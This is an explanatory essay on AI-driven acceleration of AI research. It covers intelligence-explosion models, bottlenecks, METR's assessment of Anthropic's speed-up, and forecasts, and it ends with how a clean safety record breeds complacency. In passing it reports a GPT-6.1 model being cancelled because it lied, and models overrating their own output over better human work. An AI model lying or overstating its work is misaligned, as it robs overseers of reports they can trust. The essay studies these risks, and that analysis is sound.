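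Burtsev extends this to any number of laboratories with a grid that records how much each one's improvements help each of the others. The industry is self-amplifying if the grid's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which each pass through the grid eventually multiplies a change, is above one. In one simulation, three laboratories that are each below the threshold share their advances freely. They go from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks, to much more capable superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three closed laboratories take 6.1 years, despite 25% more research effort.

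Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism makes the loop harder to judge from outside, because an inspector who measured each company separately could find every one below the threshold and miss that the industry as a whole was above it.

### Joining research to investment

The research condition holds the supply of chips fixed, but Davidson and colleagues model research and investment as feeding each other. Advances in one kind of research make other kinds more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research of every kind. Growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

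The calculation resembles Burtsev's, with kinds of research in place of laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and find that, under simplifying assumptions, the three-factor research term can be added to the two economic terms from the investment loop, one for spending on training compute and data and the other for spending on research. If the research term were 0.6 and the economic terms 0.3 and 0.2, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate even though no single term would be large enough to sustain the acceleration.

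In a simple simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors are automated. The model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. This is good evidence that a little automation elsewhere can matter a great deal when software research is fully automated, but much weaker evidence about timing, because the economic part of the loop would probably start slowly.

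### Diminishing returns

The most basic objection to self-sustaining acceleration is that ideas may get harder to find too quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares growth in AI software quality with growth in the number of human researchers, and concludes that software quality has probably grown faster, which would put *r* above 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* separately for three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the 90% ranges as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three ranges include values below 1, so the data favour acceleration but don't establish it.

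The same paper calculates how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then makes the growth rate 1.31 times as high, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

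This result is sensitive to its inputs. If efficiency initially triples each year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold speed-up takes about 29 months. If *r* is instead 0.73, the bottom of the first range, each doubling takes about 21% longer than the one before, and nine doublings take about eight years.

A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that crowding makes it less than twice as fast. But setting λ to 1 while keeping *r* the same increases the time needed for a tenfold speed-up only to about 23 months. That time depends much more on *r* than on the individual values of the two exponents.

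Estimates of *r* could be too high because AI software improved while developers were also buying far more chips. Some advances bring much larger gains when training compute is plentiful, including the transformer, the model design behind most leading systems. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software research might achieve less than its history suggests. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected more chips, and that with a fixed supply they would look for methods that work at smaller scale, as academic laboratories already do.

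The estimates could also be too low. Most of them leave out progress made after a model's initial training, including better ways of using tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can match an outstanding one, running more copies of a mediocre AI system will achieve less than the standard model predicts, but making the system smarter could achieve more.

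Economists have mainly tested these equations against industries that grew by a few percent a year, and no one has tested them on a workforce of millions that grows severalfold a year. Some research questions can't be asked until earlier ones are answered, and extra researchers can't shorten that sequence. This casts more doubt on the extreme speeds than on a modest acceleration.

### Experiments need chips

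AI researchers test most ideas by running experiments, so a million automated researchers without enough chips would spend much of their time waiting. More researchers can make up for a shortage of chips only to the extent that they can predict which ideas will work without running a large test of each one.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and experimental compute to estimate how easily one can replace the other. The result depended on how large experiments have to be. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow.

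Better algorithms wouldn't solve this problem by themselves. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run, and a laboratory has enough compute for 100 such experiments a year. When the laboratory doubles its algorithmic efficiency, each of those experiments needs half as much compute, but the laboratory uses the freed compute to train a more advanced model. Experiments relevant to that model need twice as much compute as the old ones now do, so the laboratory can still run only 100 a year.

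The best reason to think AI research could keep accelerating despite limited compute is that large experiments may not be necessary. Developers already run small models and extrapolate to larger ones, and AI researchers might get better at this. They might also find improvements by reasoning, or use methods that need less compute. But a method that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one, and nobody knows how much extrapolation could improve.

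Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the price-based findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone added almost nothing, the research loop would be weak no matter how clever the AI was.

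### Data and the spread of narrow skills

AI systems also need data to learn from. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's pace of progress beyond 2028, and human experts may struggle to demonstrate skills they lack. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Some of these data improvements, such as filtering out bad text, may work only once.

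Developers have partly avoided the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and much of AI research. An AI system can change some training code, run it and see whether training gets faster. The method is less suited to biology, where checking an answer may take months of laboratory work.

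A shortage of data might therefore limit what AI becomes good at without stopping the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that the wider economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could quickly get better at making AI more efficient while improving slowly at running a hospital. AI's research could later produce a general advance, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that extends the gains to everything else.

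### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI takes over 90% of the work in a research project and does it almost instantly, while people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. The project then takes a tenth of its former time, and faster AI cannot shorten it further. For a hundredfold speed-up, AI must do 99% of the work. A task that was a small part of the project before automation can therefore take up most of the time that remains.

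The acceleration would therefore stop if a fixed set of tasks always needed humans, but it might continue if that set kept shrinking. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. This shows that such growth is possible in principle, but whether automation will advance fast enough is unknown, because nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate. One candidate is research taste, the ability to choose which questions are worth pursuing, since it can take years to learn whether a choice was good.

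### Waiting for training runs

The largest training runs can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new model trained from scratch, researchers could complete at most four improvement cycles a year. If each cycle doubled systems' performance by some measure, four cycles would still improve it 16-fold, but no workforce, however large, could complete a fifth cycle that year.

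Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further or giving it better tools. More efficient methods would also let them reach a given level of capability with a shorter training run. But a developer can instead use the same efficiency to train a better model for the full three months, and competition may push it to do so. It is unknown how much developers can improve a model without starting from scratch.

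Ord concludes that these delays probably cannot fall below some minimum. The software that surrounds a model can change within seconds, but it is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. An AI system that kept rewriting that software without changing the model would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord suggests asking frontier developers to report how long each cycle of their feedback loop takes, since this may be a better indicator of future acceleration than the latest benchmark scores.

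### Why a spurt can end

A loop that passes the threshold can later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and expect them to be common, because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others.

Suppose training requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5. The total can't fall below 50 until someone also improves the first process. Rapid progress also ends if a method nears its own limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

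AI agents that do research may also pick the easiest improvements first. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The result is evidence of how a burst of progress fades, but later systems may do better, so it is little help in predicting how long the next burst will last.

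Even a short period of acceleration can have lasting effects. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises slightly above one and drops back well before AGI arrives. AGI still takes only 13 years, compared with 24 without the loop, and superintelligence takes 25 years instead of 96. In a version with much stronger feedback, AGI and superintelligence arrive within six months of each other.

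If each cycle of the loop improves AI by a fixed percentage and cannot get shorter than some minimum, Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. AI would first improve at a steady human pace. Progress would then accelerate as AI shortened each cycle, hold at a faster steady rate once cycles reached their minimum length, and finally level off as capability neared some limit. Someone who measured progress only while it was accelerating might expect it to accelerate forever. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because later changes may offset the measured trend. They are still useful evidence, especially if they track how returns are changing.

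### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can speed up its own development through hardware as well as software. It can design better chips for existing factories to make, or help build more and better factories.

| Loop | What AI improves | Time for one trip | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and the tools around a model | Seconds for some tools, months for a newly trained model | Harder ideas, and too few chips for experiments |
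| Chip design | The layout and structure of chips | Often years, because factories must make the new chips and data centres must install them | Factory capacity, and the limits of current manufacturing |
| Chip production | Factory equipment, robots and construction | Years, or decades for a new manufacturing technology | Building work, materials and specialised machines |

The software loop is the fastest because a developer can use an improved system for research almost immediately. It is also the easiest for one company to run, since it needs no new buildings or suppliers. Most studies of an intelligence explosion therefore concentrate on software.

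AI already helps engineers design chips. A better design can raise the output of an existing factory without new machines, so this loop avoids some of the delays in chip production, though the factory still has to make the chips. Developing a new way of making chips takes much longer. Ord's example is a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips. One cycle of improvement there could take decades. AI and robots might shorten this considerably, but they would have to build the equipment before they could benefit from it.

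The slow loops could matter most after the fast one has stalled. Twice as many chips would let a laboratory run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, and use methods that only work at large scale. Rapid software progress that ended for lack of experimental compute could therefore resume when new chips arrived, perhaps years later.

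## How much AI is speeding up AI research now

AI can speed up coding a lot while speeding up AI progress only a little, because progress also depends on other work and on compute. Suppose engineers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part five times as fast. Their work then takes 68% as long, so they get 1.47 times as much done. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and the supply of compute stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 1.21, the square root of 1.47. If better software accounts for half of AI progress and larger training runs for the other half, overall progress becomes 1.11 times as fast.

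Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a worker, a team or a whole laboratory. In this example, the uplift is 1.47 for an engineer and 1.11 for the laboratory. Figures about code and individual workers are the easiest to collect but the weakest evidence about the pace of AI progress.

### Code written by AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. This share is a poor measure of speed, because an engineer who accepts 80 lines from an AI system and types 20 saves hardly any time if checking the 80 lines takes as long as writing them. The share also rises when AI adds code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

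The amount of code engineers ship is slightly better evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks the figure still implies a large gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) finds that standard economic models all imply an uplift above 2 for Anthropic's researchers from coding agents alone. In one simple model, a researcher's output is the square root of the code they produce times the square root of everything else they do. Producing eight times the code with everything else unchanged then gives 2.8 times the output. If only a quarter of the new code is useful, the uplift falls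 to 1.4. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that work once took 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, researchers can do 1.35 times as much. AI also helps with much of the remaining work, so the full uplift is probably higher. But companies tend to automate the easiest work first, so the automated work may have taken less than 26% of researchers' time.

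### What staff report

Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. An early survey of heavy users gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to comments by METR's Hjalmar Wijk quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. Wijk suspected that staff were overestimating. A later figure, for the model Mythos Preview, was 4. In October 2026, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls put their average uplift from the company's best internal model at about 12.

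These figures may reflect a real trend, but their absolute size means little. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said that the company's survey gave little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing of the questions may have influenced the replies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* requested that Anthropic explain what it had asked staff and how long they had spent answering.

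Staff may also count time saved on work they would never have done by hand. If AI produces a set of charts in ten minutes, a researcher might feel that it saved a day, even if the charts were worth only an hour's effort.

### Controlled trials

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks, so that it could compare working times with and without them. Before they started, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

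The slowdown is out of date because the tools are much better now. But the gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason to distrust staff surveys.

METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both margins of error included zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial tended to miss the tasks where AI helped most.

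Trials like these measure how AI affects single tasks, and better tools are making even that difficult. A trial of a whole laboratory would be harder still, because the company would have to take AI away from some of its researchers for months.

### Tests of research skill

Tests can show whether AI systems can do parts of AI research, but not how much they contribute in practice. Tom's Hardware reports two of Anthropic's internal results. On the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Developers have probably tuned their real training code more than a test program, which would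 leave less room for such gains.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research taste, one of the skills that might resist automation longest. AI models and 24 experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

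This result matters because chips for experiments are scarce. If a laboratory's AI can learn as much from 100 experiments as its researchers used to learn from 230, the effect is like having 2.3 times the experimental compute. But the recruited experts may not be as good as the best researchers at a frontier developer. The tasks also had to be short enough to test, whereas some choices of research direction take years to prove right or wrong.

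Epoch AI reached a less favorable conclusion in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

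The two results are compatible. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well a model chooses experiments, while Epoch AI wanted finished work it would accept from an employee. A flawed draft can still save time if a person can repair it in an hour. But a system that overrates its own work and misses the main finding still needs a person to check it, which limits how far a laboratory can automate research. GPT-6 similarly failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

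Such tests are also becoming less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Once the best models solve nearly every task in a test, their scores can hardly rise, however much the models improve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence about a whole laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI.

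Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

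METR's access was unusually broad, though it had limits. METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received the chance to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date most employees gained access. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic was making about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

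The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. Estimates from this index were already sensitive to such choices in the spring. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives an acceleration of 1.86 or 4.28 times, depending on where the faster period begins.

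The unreleased models' scores continue the faster trend, which strengthens the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that these scores make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then went on at its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

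#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

That 80% is much less certain than the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to Brinsa, one researcher said colleagues had often skipped ideas that would take a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tested far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

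AI was mostly helping people do research and had not replaced them. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

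#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up.

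Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most. METR says that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not resolve the question. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before the assessment. The private evidence seems to have changed their minds, which makes the conclusion somewhat more credible than if it had confirmed what they already thought.

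In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version called it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

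#### Reasons for doubt

The most serious doubt is about the comparison with earlier progress. If Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, or its earlier scores were too low, a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may in fact be speeding up more than its rivals. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

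The index also favours tasks with clear answers. Developers can train models on similar tasks, which raises their scores more than their general ability. Two models with nearly the same index score differed by 17 percentage points on Epoch AI's real work.

The estimate could also be too low, because AI may be closer to automating important research than METR assumed, and Anthropic's tests are running out of hard questions. The evidence that Anthropic has sped up is good. The factor of two is a reasonable central estimate with a wide range, and AI's 80% share is an informed guess.

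### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled a laboratory's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much more. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Cotra first calculates how much more software must contribute for the overall pace of AI progress to double. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, and training compute is still growing at its old rate, software must contribute three times as much as before. If software used to account for two-thirds of progress, it must contribute 2.5 times as much. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

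She then converts the software speed-up into a labour uplift. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour. The labour uplift must therefore be the square of the software speed-up, or about 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace requires an ever-larger uplift.

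Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes for everyone else. That would be far more useful than hiring ten times as many people, because people on large teams get in each other's way.

Each step magnifies errors in the one before, and the result is especially sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. With Cotra's exponent of 0.5 on labour, a 2.5-fold rise in software progress implies a labour uplift of about 6, before she allows for ideas getting harder to find. An exponent of 0.7 would give 3.7, and 0.3 would give 21. Her figure of 10 is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but two estimates this uncertain could easily agree by chance.

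Cotra also warns that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. For that to happen, AI would have to keep increasing research speed fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and no other bottleneck could appear. METR's estimate of the current pace does not establish that either condition will hold.

### Forecasts from the AI Futures Project

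The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's figures imply a similar factor, 1.74 (2^0.8), if AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling and the contributions multiply. A 1.7-fold speedup would put actual progress about five months ahead of the group's scenario.

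They mainly forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They use several methods to estimate the date.

| Method | What it assumes | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | Progress continues at its new pace without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
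| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | The reports are accurate and uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated work | The recent trend in automation continues | Late 2027 |
| Extend the software uplift gained per index point | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | The model is sound and its earlier settings were wrong | February 2027 |

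All of the group's forecasters now think that such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

The forecast dates agree more closely than the evidence warrants, because the methods share much of their data. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecasts are too early. Others rely partly on staff reports, which METR considers very loose evidence. Most of the methods extend a short trend, and the figures on automated work cover only five months.

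The earliest date comes from a model that had just proved wrong. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now base the forecast on the few simulated histories that did reach that speed-up, but those may have reached it for the wrong reasons. When they also require the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast date becomes later. They say they have no firm conclusion about why the model was wrong.

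Their change of view still matters because they revised a published forecast when METR's estimate contradicted it. Their conclusion that progress will be fast needs weaker assumptions than predicting any particular date does. Even if AI never speeds up research further, a laboratory that keeps working at twice its earlier pace makes what used to be two years of progress every year.

### Whether the research loop sustains itself

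AI can speed up a laboratory without making the acceleration self-sustaining. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether the research loop was strong enough to sustain itself. They started from reports that AI had made engineers four times as productive while the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 16 points. That is a compounded productivity gain of about 9% per point, less than the roughly 15% the loop needed.

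Their three-factor condition, which requires the product of the factors to exceed one, gives the same answer. Research effort's response to capability is ln(4)/16, or about 0.087. If returns to research are 1 and capability's response to efficiency is 6.5, the product is 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, which is below the threshold of one.

The result depends heavily on returns to research. Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates of these returns range from 1.2, which gives a product of 0.68, to 1.9, which gives 1.07. The loop sustains itself if returns are above about 1.8, which is well within the range consistent with the data.

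But the papers define returns slightly differently. Cunningham and colleagues count experimental compute as part of research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses returns to judge whether growth in research labour can outweigh diminishing returns. If experimental compute was also growing, an estimate that attributes all of the progress to labour will be too high. If half of the progress came from compute, the 1.07 falls to about 0.5.

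The lower figure has a similar weakness, because the reported fourfold uplift applies to engineers. If labour makes up half of research effort, four times the labour only doubles total effort. Each index point then adds 4.4%, and the product falls from 0.56 to 0.28. These adjustments make it less likely, on the evidence available in September, that the loop had passed the threshold.

### What METR's estimate changes

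METR's November estimate is consistent with the September calculation. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving, whereas self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much each further improvement adds to research. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still raise the pace considerably. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rates and the loop's strength stays at 0.56, progress eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the pace it would have without the loop. One might therefore expect a laboratory with such a loop to move twice as fast.

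The November evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. The 9% is an average since coding agents first appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising recently. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each index point now brings more uplift than earlier points did.

Uplift reported by staff tripled from 4 in the spring to 12 in October. At the threshold rate of 15% per index point, uplift would triple over about eight points. If both reports were accurate and the index rose by less than eight points between them, the latest improvements would have been enough to sustain acceleration, even with returns of 1. But the two figures come from different surveys, and the increase may reflect changes in the question or in respondents' enthusiasm. Both figures also describe individual workers, so they overstate the gain in research effort for the reason given earlier.

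The research loop at Anthropic might therefore be near the threshold or past it, but the public evidence is too weak to tell. Cunningham and colleagues say that the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratories, how developers divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but the company redacted them along with other evidence.

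## How a run of success weakens caution

In the complacency loop, a developer releases an AI system and no disaster follows. The people in charge come to believe the risk is lower than they had thought, so they shorten tests, permit more uses or check less of the system's work. Releases become faster and cheaper, and more people use AI for more tasks. Each month without a disaster then seems to confirm that the old precautions were excessive.

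A good record can also justify less caution, though becoming more confident than the record supports is complacency. US regulators once kept twin-engined airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985 they extended the limit in steps, to two hours and then three, for aircraft whose engines rarely shut down in flight. For each step they set a maximum shutdown rate, measured over many flying hours.

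### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has the same chance, *p*, of failing each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent. The chance of *n* safe uses in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after *n* uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

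After 1,000 safe uses, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 1 in 333. A system that fails once in 500 uses would still have about a 13% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure, so 1,000 safe uses aren't enough to rule that rate out. Ruling it out takes about 1,500 safe uses, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million. Even that may not be enough for a widely used system, because at one failure per million, a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

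The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but AI developers keep replacing theirs. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models within weeks, as Gangwar (2026) recounts in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. If a new model behaves much like the old one, the old model's record is still some evidence of how the new one will behave. But nobody knows how much, and the new model may fail in ways the old one wasn't capable of. People also use models for new tasks, and safely answering a million questions doesn't give a model a record of running a company's computers unsupervised.

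Correlated failures weaken the evidence further. Copies of a model share the same flaws, so something that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Suppose 1,000 uses come in ten batches, and all the uses in a batch succeed or fail together. The record then contains only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. The bound also rises when failures go unnoticed, and it doubles if people detect only half of them.

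The rule of three limits only what developers can conclude from an absence of accidents, and they have other evidence. They can learn more from a thousand determined attempts to make a model misbehave than from a thousand ordinary conversations, and understanding why a safeguard works may justify trusting it sooner.

### Challenger and the acceptance of warning signs

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. By the rule of three, those 24 flights were compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 8. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers put the rate at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100. The shuttle programme eventually lost the crew on two of its 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

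*Challenger* broke up because rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket and hot gas escaped. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records and interviews to trace how engineers and managers had treated earlier damage to the rings. The design allowed for no damage, but when a ring came back eroded in 1981, engineers studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights also returned safely with damaged rings, and people came to consider a wider range of damage normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

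After one flight, the erosion was a third of a ring's radius deep. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint, so the next flight could erode a ring more deeply.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F, the coldest of any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company's managers then reversed it. Vaughan argues that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures, under pressure to keep to the schedule, and did not think they were gambling with lives. Complacency can therefore look like careful engineering to the people doing it. But *Challenger* became famous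 because it ended in disaster, and other organisations may have accepted similar anomalies for good reasons and had no accident. The case shows how complacency works, but not how often it occurs.

### Near misses that people count as successes

Experiments avoid part of that problem because the researcher can change the outcome while keeping the decision the same. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which failure was averted partly by chance. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure through luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed much lower.

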